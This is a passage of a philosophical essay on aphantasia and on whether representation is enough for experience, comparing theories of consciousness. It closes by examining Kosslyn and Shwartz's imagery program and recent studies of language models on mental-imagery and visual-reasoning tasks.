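The claim that conscious thought requires imagery can concern either phenomenal or access consciousness, in Block's terms, and the evidence from aphantasia counts much more strongly against the claim about access consciousness. Carruthers says that thoughts without imagery are not access conscious, meaning that they aren't available for reasoning, decisions and report. If he were right, people with total aphantasia would have no access-conscious thoughts. Yet they plan, make decisions and explain their reasons like anyone else. Krempel adds that people with aphantasia scored slightly higher on IQ tests than people with extremely vivid imagery. To keep his view, Carruthers would have to say that people with total aphantasia do have images and are wrong about this throughout their lives.

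It is harder to show that their thoughts are *phenomenally* conscious. For this premise, Lennon relies on posts in an online aphantasia forum. One person writes, "I just think. There aren't words or images that go with it." Another says he feels his thoughts in an abstract way. Lennon takes these people to be describing what it is like to think, and sees no reason to doubt them.

A defender of the sensory constraint can accept these reports as true. Someone who says "I just think" may mean that he knows what he is thinking, although there is nothing it is like to think it. Someone who says he *feels* his thoughts may be describing a sense of effort or unease, which Prinz could count as bodily sensation. These people weren't answering a question about phenomenal consciousness, which few people outside philosophy distinguish from knowing what one thinks.

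Krempel argues that denying any feeling to these thoughts has the implausible result that, apart from perceptions, emotions and bodily sensations, there is nothing it is like to be a person with total aphantasia. But this result is less drastic than it sounds, because such a person still sees the room, feels hungry and worries about being late. The view only denies that his thoughts add anything to what all this is like.

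Many supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory would not welcome that answer. Their view requires that thinking about rabbits be a different experience from thinking about attached rabbit parts, and mental images can't account for that difference. If Lennon is right, people with aphantasia provide some evidence that thinking has a phenomenal character of its own. Supporters would still need a further argument to show that this character is specific enough to distinguish the two thoughts.

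Lennon tentatively suggests that philosophers may disagree about this because their minds differ. Those who find only images and inner speech in their thinking may have unusually vivid imagery, while those who notice something more may have less imagery to distract them. Giving both groups the VVIQ and a questionnaire about inner speech would be an easy first test.

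## Whether representation is enough for experience

Philosophers have also tried to explain experience in terms of representation. On this view, when the visualising flatmate pictures her kitchen, what this is like for her depends on how her image represents it. But the other flatmate may have an image that represents the kitchen in the same way and yet experience nothing. If so, representing the kitchen isn't enough for the experience, and these philosophers need to say what else the visualising flatmate has.

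### Representationalism

Their view is called *representationalism*. Pautz's *Representationalism About Consciousness* (2020) introduces it by comparing experience to belief. Believing that the kettle is on is a matter of representing the world as being a certain way, and representationalists hold that being conscious of the smell of coffee is too.

An after-image described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) shows the appeal of the view that representation is enough for experience. A red flash bulb goes off, and Bertie then sees a green blob. Nothing in the room or in his brain is green, so if the blob exists, it seems not to be physical. Representationalists reply that the blob doesn't exist and that Bertie's visual system wrongly represents one. They say it is green only in the sense that Pegasus has wings, and they can say the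 same about an imagined green apple. Explaining how the brain produces experience then becomes part of explaining how it represents the world, and many representationalists think representation is easier for a materialist to explain.

Chalmers (2004), in *The Representational Character of Experience*, distinguishes two versions of representationalism. *Pure* representationalists hold that content alone determines what an experience is like. *Impure* representationalists hold that it also depends on how someone represents the content, for example visually rather than in a belief, or in a way that lets her report it.

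Almost all representationalists accept an impure version, because it is easy to represent a colour without experiencing it. You can signal "red" with flags from a cliff, or write "rouge" on a blackboard. But they disagree about what else an experience needs:

- **Fred Dretske** requires the representation to be sensory and *systemic*, which means roughly that its content comes from the function of the sensory system that produces it, and not from anything the individual has learned.
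- **William Lycan** appeals to its *functional role*, or what causes it and what it causes in turn.
- **Michael Tye** requires, among other things, that the content be ready to influence beliefs and desires.
- **David Chalmers** suggests that the person must represent the content in a *phenomenal* manner, and he doesn't think this manner reduces to a functional role.

Alex Byrne argued in 2001 for a narrower claim, that two experiences can't differ in what they are like unless they also differ in content. His claim is only about how experiences differ from each other, so it doesn't imply that every state with the same content as an experience is itself an experience.

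### Tye's account of imagery

Tye applied representationalism to imagery in *The Imagery Debate* (1991). Crane (1993) begins a review of the book by asking whether frogs have lips, a question that many people answer by picturing a frog and inspecting it. On Tye's account, the image they use is partly like a picture and partly like a description. It is an array of cells in a medium that vision also uses. As in Kosslyn's array, relations between the cells represent spatial relations between parts of the frog. But each cell can also contain symbols for colour, brightness and texture, and the whole array has a sentence attached with the content "This represents a frog".

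So far this account describes only the format of images. Tye explains what picturing the frog is like only by the image's content, and he denies that images have other felt qualities that don't represent anything. But a brain could presumably contain such an array, with the same content, while its owner experienced nothing.

Tye's later theory can allow for this. In his books of 1995 and 2000, he identifies what an experience is like with content that is poised, abstract, nonconceptual and intentional (PANIC). Intentional content represents something. The content is nonconceptual because, for instance, you can see more shades of green than you have concepts for. It is abstract because no particular object is part of it, so seeing your kitchen window could be exactly like seeing a perfect copy. It is poised if it is available to directly affect what you believe and want. Both flatmates' images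 could be abstract, nonconceptual and intentional, so for Tye the difference between them would have to be that only hers is poised.

### The matched-pair argument

The flatmates provide an argument against pure representationalism:

1. Two people have imagistic representations with the same content.
2. One of them has an imagery experience, and the other has none.
3. If content alone fixed what it is like to be in a state, they would have the same experience.
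4. So content alone does not fix it.

Chalmers reaches this conclusion without mentioning imagery. He thinks people can represent most or all contents unconsciously, in beliefs or in subconscious perception, so representing a certain content can't be enough for having a certain experience. He mentions two ways to resist this argument. Dan Lloyd denies that unconscious representation is possible, and Michael Thau suggests that some special contents occur only in experiences. Thau could say that her image of the kitchen has a content that his lacks.

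The flatmates add to Chalmers's argument because they may match in more than content. The word "rouge" on a blackboard differs from an experience of red in many ways, so an impure representationalist can easily say what it lacks. But if the same kind of visual system produces both flatmates' images in the same way, both images are sensory and arguably systemic, and Dretske's conditions don't separate them. If both images are also equally ready to influence belief, Tye's conditions don't either. Lycan can always find a difference in role, since her image leads her to say "I can see it" and his doesn't, but this difference in what they say is a poor explanation of why their experiences differ.

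Chalmers's own version of representationalism is consistent with this case, however closely the two images match. Only she represents the kitchen in a phenomenal manner, because representing something in that manner involves experiencing it. For the same reason, his version doesn't explain why only she has the experience. Chalmers accepts this, because he doesn't think representationalists have to reduce consciousness to anything more basic.

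Thompson (2007), in *Representationalism and the phenomenology of mental imagery*, compares two experiences that one person can have in turn, seeing a bottle of wine on the table and visualising it with closed eyes. Both experiences may represent the bottle as having the same properties, but the visualised bottle seems absent, and visualising it takes effort. Thompson concludes that what an experience is like depends on both the properties it represents and the activity of seeing or imagining.

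An impure representationalist can agree, and count seeing and visualising as different manners of representing. A purer one could reply that the contents do differ, perhaps because only seeing represents the bottle as being there now. But a good answer to Thompson would explain why one experience differs from another, and that may not help explain why one of the flatmates has an experience at all.

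### Whether the two images match

Both flatmates represent five windows, but the argument works only if his image also represents everything else that hers does. If hers represents the height of the sills and the colour of the curtains, his must too.

Chang and colleagues could decode what people were trying to imagine equally well whether or not they had aphantasia. This doesn't show that the two groups' representations had the same content, because decoding can succeed when a representation contains only a small part of what someone is trying to imagine. Suppose two people imagine striped patches that are red or green, vertical or horizontal, and on the left or the right, which makes eight possible patches. The first person's images represent all three features, and the second person's represent only the side. If a researcher tests only a red vertical patch on the left and a green horizontal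 one on the right, an ideal decoder is always right for both people. If the researcher tests all eight, the decoder is still always right for the first person, but for the second it can only narrow the answer down to the four patches on one side, so it is right a quarter of the time. That is still twice the chance rate of one in eight, even though the two people's images don't match.

Cross-decoding failed in Chang's aphantasia group, which makes a match more doubtful. *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia* mentions a similar result from Liu and colleagues, who found no shared representation of imagined and seen things in the fusiform imagery node of people with aphantasia. Different patterns of activity can carry the same content, so neither result proves that the contents differ. But a shared code would have been the best evidence that they are the same, and without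 it the first premise has little direct support.

Representationalists can't infer a difference in content from the difference in experience without assuming their theory. But Phillips's explanation of aphantasia gives them an independent reason to expect the content to differ. On his view, the flatmate who sees nothing represents the kitchen's layout but not its colours, and he experiences only the layout. If that is right, aphantasia supports representationalism.

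### When access is not enough

If the images do match, Tye has to say that only one of them is poised. He faces a similar problem with blindsight, and replies that people with blindsight don't believe their guesses, so the information behind the guesses isn't poised to influence belief. He can't say this about the flatmate, who believes that he has five windows and would order five blinds. If this belief comes straight from an image, the image was poised, and on Tye's theory the flatmate should have experienced it.

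This would be an example of what Michel and colleagues call blank access. If blank access occurs, it is a problem for the view that a representation becomes an experience by becoming available to thought. Ned Block and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, two of the four people who proposed blank access, hold very different theories of consciousness, so one can take the idea seriously without sharing either theory.

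Tye's best reply is that the number is available to the flatmate but the image isn't. This reply would be weaker if the flatmate could also answer questions he had never thought about, such as which of two sills is lower or which of two curtains is paler. The more of these questions he could answer, the harder it would be to believe that he gets only finished results and can't consult the image itself.

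Michel and colleagues suggest that many people with aphantasia who rely on words and rules may do so mainly because they are unaware that they can form images. This helps Tye, because someone who is unaware of an image can't decide to consult it. The image would then be less available to that person than an image is to someone who experiences it, so the difference in experience would go with a difference in access.

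### Images outside the workspace

Scientific theories of consciousness also try to explain what separates a conscious representation from an unconscious one. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind has a *global workspace*, which is like a noticeboard that many specialised processes can read. Most processing, such as finding the edges of a window, stays local. In his theory, a representation becomes conscious when it reaches the workspace and becomes available to memory, language and planning at the same time. Stanislas Dehaene and others identify the workspace with long-range connections in the brain, especially those involving frontal and parietal areas. They think entry is all or nothing. If a signal is strong enough, activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself, which they call *ignition*.

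On this theory, an unexperienced image is one that doesn't reach the workspace. Liu and colleagues, including Dehaene, found reduced connectivity in aphantasia, which fits this fairly well. In *Aphantasia as a functional disconnection*, Liu and Bartolomeo (2025) suggest that such a disconnection could explain how people accurately remember what things look like without having an image of them.

The behavioural evidence fits less well with the idea that people with aphantasia have images that stay outside the workspace. When experimenters mask a word so that people don't report seeing it, the word can still speed up their responses to related words, but they can't say what it was or reason about it. We would expect images outside the workspace to behave similarly, with automatic effects on vision and little use in deliberate thought. But experiments have found that priming from images is mostly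 missing in aphantasia, even when nobody asks for an image, while people with aphantasia can answer questions about how things look and act on their answers.

A workspace theorist can explain this by saying that people with aphantasia have no images, or only poor ones, and that their factual knowledge reaches the workspace by another route. This explanation protects the theory, but it means that aphantasia isn't an example of unexperienced imagery. A real case of blank access, in which the whole brain could use the content of an image but the person still experienced nothing, would be much harder to accommodate, because it would mean that being in the workspace is not enough for experience.

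### Loops in the visual system

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme looks for the difference within the visual system. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep from the early visual cortex to higher areas. He thinks this sweep produces no experience, and that experience begins when the higher areas and the early visual cortex exchange signals in a loop, which he calls *recurrent processing*. He doesn't think the loop has to include the frontal cortex, or that the person has to be able to report what she experiences.

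Imagery is an awkward case for Lamme because it seems to run in the opposite direction from perception. Some researchers call it "vision in reverse" because the prefrontal cortex starts the process, memory supplies the content, and the visual cortex becomes active last. So when someone tries to imagine a patch, activity in V1 already depends on signals from higher areas. If such signals were enough for experience, Chang's participants with aphantasia should have experienced the patches. But Lamme thinks experience requires a loop, and signals could reach V1 without V1 sending anything useful back. fMRI is too slow to show whether V1 did.

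Normal loops in someone who experienced no imagery would be direct evidence against Lamme's theory. He could reply that the person has an experience but can't report it, since his theory separates experience from report. But if he always gave this reply, no result from people who report no imagery could count against the theory.

Patients who keep vivid imagery after damage to the early visual cortex are a separate problem for Lamme's theory. They are counterexamples if the loops must include V1, but Lamme could say that loops among higher visual areas can also produce imagery.

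### Awareness of one's own image

Higher-order theories, from which Coleman's account starts, can easily describe an unexperienced image. In David Rosenthal's version, the flatmate has an image of a window but no suitable thought that he has it. His image could be just like hers, so a higher-order theorist can accept the matched pair.

But if he lacks only a thought *about* his image, the image should still have its usual side effects, such as the pupil response. A higher-order theorist could add that people who are unaware of their images form weaker ones, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theory.

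On some versions of the theory, a person can also have the thought without the state it is about, and still have the experience. Someone could therefore vividly experience picturing a window when nothing in her visual system represented one. Such a case would support these versions and count against Lamme's view that experience depends on activity in the visual system.

In Lau's version, the brain needs the higher-order process to tell whether activity in the visual cortex comes from the outside world, the person's own imagination or random noise. The brain sometimes gets this wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment, published in 1910, in which Cheves Perky asked people to picture objects such as a banana while she secretly projected faint pictures of those objects. The participants took the projections for their own mental images.

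Lau calls the sorting process *perceptual reality monitoring* and thinks it depends on the prefrontal cortex. Roughly, if this process classifies a signal as coming from the world, the person seems to see something. If it classifies the signal as imagination, she has an imagery experience, and if it classifies the signal as noise, she experiences nothing.

People with aphantasia might then form visual signals that their brains dismiss as noise. Many of them dream in pictures, so the sorting would also have to work differently during sleep. The theory also suggests that they should rarely make the mistake Perky's participants made, but people with no images at all would rarely make it either, so this would be weak evidence for the theory. A more informative test would change how the brain of someone with aphantasia sorts visual signals without changing the signals themselves. If Lau is right,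 this could give that person an imagery experience.

### Generation, integration and amplification

Jianghao Liu developed *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia* specifically for imagery. He builds on the workspace theory and divides the formation of a conscious image into three stages:

1. **Generation:** stored knowledge and memories of past events reactivate the visual cortex.
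2. **Integration:** the brain binds features such as colour and shape into an object or scene like those in perception.
3. **Amplification:** the activity passes a threshold and ignites a wider network, which makes the image conscious.

Liu attributes differences in the vividness of images to integration, which comes in degrees. On his model, people with weak imagery integrate features inefficiently. Amplification, by contrast, is all or nothing. He thinks attention is necessary but not sufficient for a conscious image. In his account of aphantasia, generation still works, but integration, amplification or both are impaired because attention networks in the frontal and parietal lobes don't influence the visual cortex normally.

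On this model, unexperienced visual activity could be of two kinds. If the flatmate with aphantasia integrates the features of his kitchen normally but doesn't amplify the result, he has a perception-like image that he doesn't experience. Cross-decoding should then work, and his image could match his flatmate's. If integration fails, he has only something like separate features, such as a patch of colour and an edge, and cross-decoding should fail. Liu thinks failed integration fits the evidence better, so he denies that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery, although he accepts that they have unconscious visual representations.

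Since aphantasia can result from a failure at either stage, the model fits both successful and failed cross-decoding. To test it, researchers would have to use one measure to identify which stage fails in each person, then predict the result of a second measure. For example, if a decoder trained on seeing also works when a person with aphantasia tries to imagine something, that person's visual features should be properly bound but fail to ignite the wider network.

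It is also unclear how the model explains what people with aphantasia know. Liu says they keep cognitive access to visual knowledge but lack phenomenal consciousness. If amplification gives access to an image, and amplification fails in people with aphantasia, they must get this knowledge in some other way, perhaps from stored facts. In that case, the activity in their visual cortex may not contribute to their correct answers.

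Liu has since worked with Scholz and others on an extended model in which the brain also integrates an image with signals from inside the body. They suggest that the visual activity in aphantasia is a "sensory precursor" rather than an image. This fits the failures of cross-decoding, but those failures were already known when they suggested it.

The table separates what each theory implies from what its supporters could add to protect it.

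| Theory | What it implies about an image nobody experiences | What would count against it | What supporters could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANIC (Tye) | The image is not ready to influence belief directly | Someone forms beliefs straight from an image he doesn't experience | Only the result reaches belief, not the image |
| Global workspace (Baars, Dehaene) | The image stays outside the workspace and is no use for flexible reasoning | Someone can report and reason about details of an image he doesn't experience | He uses stored facts and has no image |
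| Recurrent processing (Lamme) | Higher and lower visual areas do not exchange signals in the right kind of loop | Normal loops without any experience | He has an experience that he cannot report |
| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | The person has no suitable thought about the image | A suitable thought about the image without any experience | Images without awareness are weaker, so they have fewer side effects |
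| Reality monitoring (Lau) | The brain treats the signal as noise | The brain attributes the signal to imagination, but the person experiences nothing | The sorting works differently in dreams |
| Generation, integration and amplification (Liu) | The image is integrated but not amplified | An image passes all three stages without any experience | A further stage, such as integration with bodily signals |

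Most of these results would be hard to obtain. An experimenter can mask a picture to compare brain activity with and without the experience of seeing it, but Liu points out that nobody knows how to mask an image the brain generates itself. He also thinks telling the stages apart will require faster methods than fMRI.

The flashes of imagery that many people with aphantasia report could partly replace a mask. If someone had a flash on some trials and not on others, researchers could compare her brain activity with and without the experience while she tried to imagine the same thing. This would avoid comparing two different people, but researchers would still have to check that the content was the same on both kinds of trial. Flashes are also brief and unpredictable, so recording enough of them in a scanner would require many trials and a very patient participant.

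## Computer programs and language models that do imagery tasks

People with aphantasia are an imperfect test of whether representation depends on experience, because any unexperienced images they have might get their content from their other experiences. A computer program may have no experiences at all. If such a program could form and use images, it would be a clearer example of representation without experience than any person could be. But a program might do an imagery task without using an imagistic representation, and it might use one without experiencing anything, so whether it uses images and whether it has experiences require separate evidence.

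### Drawing a chair from memory

Stephen Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote a program that formed and inspected images, and described it in *A Simulation of Visual Imagery* (1977). Kosslyn and colleagues explained it more fully in 1979. For an object such as a chair, the program stored a list of the points that make up its appearance and a separate file of facts, such as that a chair has a cushion. To form an image, the program filled in cells of an array.

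The list gave each point as a distance *r* from the centre and an angle θ. Suppose a corner of the chair's back is at *r* = 10 and θ = 30°. To draw the chair twice as large, the program multiplies every *r* by 2, moving the corner to *r* = 20. To draw it lying on its back, the program adds 90° to every θ, moving the corner to 120°. Kosslyn and colleagues had chosen this format because it makes size and position easy to change. They noticed only later that it also implied people could form an image of a tilted object directly, and their preliminary data suggested that people can.

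The program added the cushion as follows:

1. A procedure called PICTURE drew the outline of the chair in the array.
2. The program looked up the parts of a chair in its file of facts, and found that a cushion goes on the seat.
3. FIND searched the array for the pattern of points that makes up a seat.
4. PUT worked out how large the cushion had to be, and PICTURE drew it there.

If the chair was too small for FIND to pick out the seat, the program left out the cushion. Kosslyn and colleagues used this to explain why people form small images faster but take longer to find parts in them.

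The program also used FIND to answer questions, such as whether the chair has arms. If the image was too small, ZOOM moved the points outwards from the centre. SCAN shifted the whole pattern to bring another part of it to the centre, where the array was sharpest, and ROTATE moved the points around a pivot. All three worked in small steps, so larger changes took longer, as they do in people.

Pylyshyn would say that these times come from the rule about small steps and not from the array. Kosslyn and colleagues used the rule because a program that moves in small steps can check after each one whether it has gone far enough, and any distortion is small enough to correct easily. The program could also have erased the image and redrawn it at the new size, which they called a "blink" transformation. People were generally slower when asked to do this than when they changed the size gradually.

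### A model of imagery or an example of it

Kosslyn and colleagues wrote the program to help develop a theory about people. They compared it to a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel, which needs wings of the right shape but can be made of any material. A model aeroplane doesn't have to fly, so perhaps a model of imagery doesn't have to have images. But some models do what they model. For example, a program that simulates someone doing long division also divides numbers.

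Whether this program had images depends mostly on how one defines imagery. If imagery is an experience, as an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds, the program had none, because hardly anyone would say that it experienced a chair. Nanay's 2020 definition also excludes the program, which had no sensory cortex. The encyclopedia's newer definition is harder to apply, because it isn't clear that the pattern in the array was a perceptual representation.

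In Kosslyn's theory, the array stands for a "visual buffer" that people use for both seeing and imagining. The program had no visual input, so it used its array only for imagery. The array therefore clearly has a picture-like format, but it is a doubtful example of an imagistic representation. The case for calling it imagistic would be much stronger if the programmers had connected a camera that filled in the same array, and the program had used FIND to recognise real chairs.

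The program is a better example than any person in one respect, because anyone who reads its code can check that FIND uses the array. Researchers can find a pattern in someone's visual cortex without knowing whether the person uses it.

### An umbrella made of letters

A later experiment tested whether people can discover something new in an image. Chambers and Reisberg had reported in 1985 that people who pictured a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit never found the second animal in their image, though they could find it after drawing the figure from memory. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that an image is an interpretation rather than something like a picture that one can reinterpret.

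In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) tried to show that people can recognise something in a mental image that they had not been told about. They asked 12 students to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and place a capital J at the bottom, guessing after each step what the figure would turn out to be. Judging by their drawings, 11 of the 12 pictured it correctly. Ten of those 11 said it was an umbrella, and nobody said so before the last step. Finke and colleagues concluded that images contain enough geometric information for this kind of recognition.

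The umbrella is the best-known item, but it was unusually easy. Across all six items in that experiment, students who had pictured the figure correctly named it in 23 of 48 cases, and 18 of those were the umbrella or a musical note. Six students correctly pictured a yield sign, but none of them recognised it. Slezak (1992), in *When Can Visual Images Be Re-Interpreted?*, says the picture theory seems to directly predict that people can reinterpret their images. In *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, he questions the methods Finke and colleagues used to show that they can.

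### Language models and the letter task

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave this task to large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They used 12 items from Finke and colleagues and wrote 48 new ones. In one new item, you imagine two lowercase o's side by side and touching, add a third on top in the centre, and then add a lowercase v at the bottom. The result could be an ice cream, a bunch of balloons or a bouquet.

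The models read the instructions, while 100 people heard them in recordings and answered 15 items each without drawing. Since many items had more than one reasonable answer, 376 other people rated how well each answer described a picture of the finished figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to answers that only repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, even when told not to. McCarty and Morales therefore also rated every answer, and their ratings made up half of each score.

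| | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro (OpenAI) | 3.31 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3.13 |
| **People** | **2.85** |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 VL (Alibaba; trained on images and text) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba; trained on text) | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales count the top four models as better than people. However, o3's lead (p = 0.0067) does not meet the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to correct for 18 comparisons. People also gave answers like "I don't know" 54 times, which the models never did. But even if each of these answers scored 1, leaving them out would raise the human average only to about 2.92.

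Nobody seems to have independently replicated the results yet, or published scores for models released in 2026. McCarty and Morales added Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, when they revised the paper. Newer models may well score higher, but that wouldn't show how they do the tasks.

### Words, pictures or something else

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations of the models' success. A model might reason in a sentence-like format using only what it learned from text. It might reason in that format but also draw on what it learned from images in training. Or it might form something like internal pictures. McCarty and Morales favour the first two explanations and suggest that language alone may be enough for a task that psychologists thought required pictures.

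Part of their evidence is that models did better when they wrote out more reasoning before answering. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 at the lowest reasoning setting. When o3 had to generate and use an image at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77.

It is easy to see how words could be enough for the umbrella:

1. A capital D has a straight edge on the left and a curve on the right.
2. A quarter turn to the left moves whatever was on the left to the bottom and whatever was on the right to the top.
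3. So the turned D is a dome with a flat bottom.
4. A J is a vertical line with a hook at its lower end.
5. A dome on top of a stick with a hooked end is an umbrella.

These steps don't require a picture, though they do require knowing what letters and umbrellas look like. A correct answer from a language model is therefore no better evidence of an image than a correct answer from a person with aphantasia, who may also have used words. The one person in the study with the lowest possible VVIQ score still came fifth out of 100.

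The models may also have seen the 12 original items before, since these have been in print since 1989 and the models were trained on much of the internet. McCarty and Morales reply that the other 48 items were new, and that no model solved all of the original ones. This makes it unlikely that the models just remembered the answers. But they may still have learned from descriptions of icons and letter shapes that a triangle under some circles is often an ice cream, which would make the final step easier. One could test this with figures that look like familiar objects but that people rarely build out of letters.

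McCarty and Morales's case for a sentence-like format is weaker than their case that models can do the task. Perhaps o3 did worse with generated images only because the image generator makes mistakes. Although these models take in and produce text, they work with long lists of numbers in between, and such a list can contain a layout, as Kosslyn and Shwartz's array did. McCarty and Morales acknowledge that language models can develop internal representations of spatial layout from text, and suggest that the models may have something like spatial imagery, which Phillips thinks people with aphantasia use.

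To find out, researchers would have to look inside a model while it does the task. They could try to decode the J's position from the model's internal numbers, then change those numbers to put the J at the top of the dome. If the model stopped answering "umbrella", it was using that information. This still wouldn't distinguish a layout from an internal sentence such as "the J is at the bottom". Moving the J a little at a time would be more informative, because researchers could see whether the model's answers change gradually and in the way one would expect from the resulting shapes.

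### Drawing pictures while reasoning

Some newer models can produce pictures while they reason, as a person might sketch on scrap paper. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps models solve puzzles. Their five kinds of puzzle include fitting shapes together, unfolding a punched sheet of paper, and getting a red car out of a crowded car park by moving the cars that block it. They placed the cars at odd angles so that a model couldn't easily turn the puzzle into a grid.

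Drawing pictures did not consistently help the models. The version of Gemini 3 that draws pictures did no better at the car park puzzle than the version that reasons only in text, and text-only models often did better than models that drew. Models that answered by generating a video never did better than chance. The pictures often contained errors, which built up from one step to the next. But even when the researchers gave them correct pictures, the models used them poorly on most of the puzzles.

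Zeller and colleagues also described the car park in words and numbers, giving each car's position, size and direction. People would find this version very tedious, but Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well on it as the five PhD students the team had tested on the puzzle. So, at least for this puzzle, these models were better at calculating with coordinates than at using a picture.

The versions of Gemini with and without pictures may differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't quite isolate the effect of the pictures. The test with o3 comes closer because it used the same model with and without an image generator, and the generator didn't help there either. Both tests used models from 2025, and image generation has been improving.

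### Visual steps that nobody sees

Instead of drawing, other models produce *latent visual tokens*, internal codes that replace words in the middle of the reasoning and are supposed to carry visual information. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) compares the tokens a model produces for a picture with those for a slightly altered copy and for an unrelated picture. The altered copy's tokens were more similar to the original's than the unrelated picture's were, so the tokens do carry information about the picture. But as with activity in V1, this doesn't show that anything uses the information.

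Whether a system uses imagery to reach an answer is much easier to test in a model than in a brain, because researchers can replace the model's tokens and see whether its answer changes. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), replacing the tokens with random noise hardly changed the answers on three sets of visual questions. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes similar tests on four systems, in which the tokens had little or no effect on the answers. The models still had the original input, so they may not have needed the tokens. But if a system gives nearly the same answers when noise replaces its supposed images, its success is not evidence that it reasons with images.

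Zeller and colleagues had a slightly more positive result. They trained a model to use latent visual tokens, and it beat the text-only models on car park puzzles that took two or three moves. But training a model on text alone helped nearly as much, so most of the gain probably came from practice with the puzzle.

In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) built a model that has to use an internal layout. They gave a small language model a workspace where it stores each object's position, angle, size and outline as numbers. Suppose the model is given a triangle at (−0.6, 0) and a cup at (0.2, 0), told to move the triangle 0.8 to the right, and asked whether the triangle ends up inside the cup. A language model could work out from the text that −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2. To prevent this, Magnan and Kozlowski hid the earlier text when the model answered, so that it could use only the workspace.

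They can then replace the contents of the workspace with zeros or random numbers and check whether the answers go wrong. They report that the answers depend on the workspace. This is good evidence that the model uses a spatial representation, but its designers left it no alternative, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models have anything similar.

The workspace is also not much like a picture, since it has no array of cells and records an object's position separately from its shape. Magnan and Kozlowski chose this design, citing people with aphantasia as evidence that spatial understanding doesn't require visual images. Whether the workspace counts as imagery again depends on whether its representations are perceptual, and this model, like Kosslyn and Shwartz's program, has no senses.

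### Experience in machines

None of these experiments tests whether a machine experiences an image. Researchers who study imagery in people start from what those people say about their experience, but this doesn't work well with language models. A model that has learned from millions of people describing their mental images may write "I can see an umbrella" whether or not it experiences anything. For the same reason, its answers to a vividness questionnaire would be poor evidence of experience.

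One could instead apply a theory of consciousness, such as the global workspace theory or Lamme's, to the way the model works. The theories may well disagree about a given machine, and the evidence from aphantasia has not shown which of them is right. (Magnan and Kozlowski's workspace shares only a name with the global workspace. It is a store for objects, and nobody claims that whatever enters it becomes conscious.)

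This limits how far machines can support the argument that representation does not depend on experience. Still, Kosslyn and Shwartz's program certainly uses its array, and few people would think it has experiences, so it seems to be an example of representation without experience.

Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory can reply that the array represents a chair only because the programmers meant it to, just as a drawing represents a chair because the artist meant it to. The array's content would then come from the programmers' experiences. This is plausible for a program in which programmers decided what every cell stands for, but less plausible for a language model that developed an internal layout in training, because nobody decided what its numbers stand for. A supporter could say that the content comes from the conscious people who wrote the training text. But if researchers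 found such a layout, and the model gave correct answers only when the layout matched the figure in the instructions, a follower of Millikan could explain what it represents without mentioning anyone's experience.
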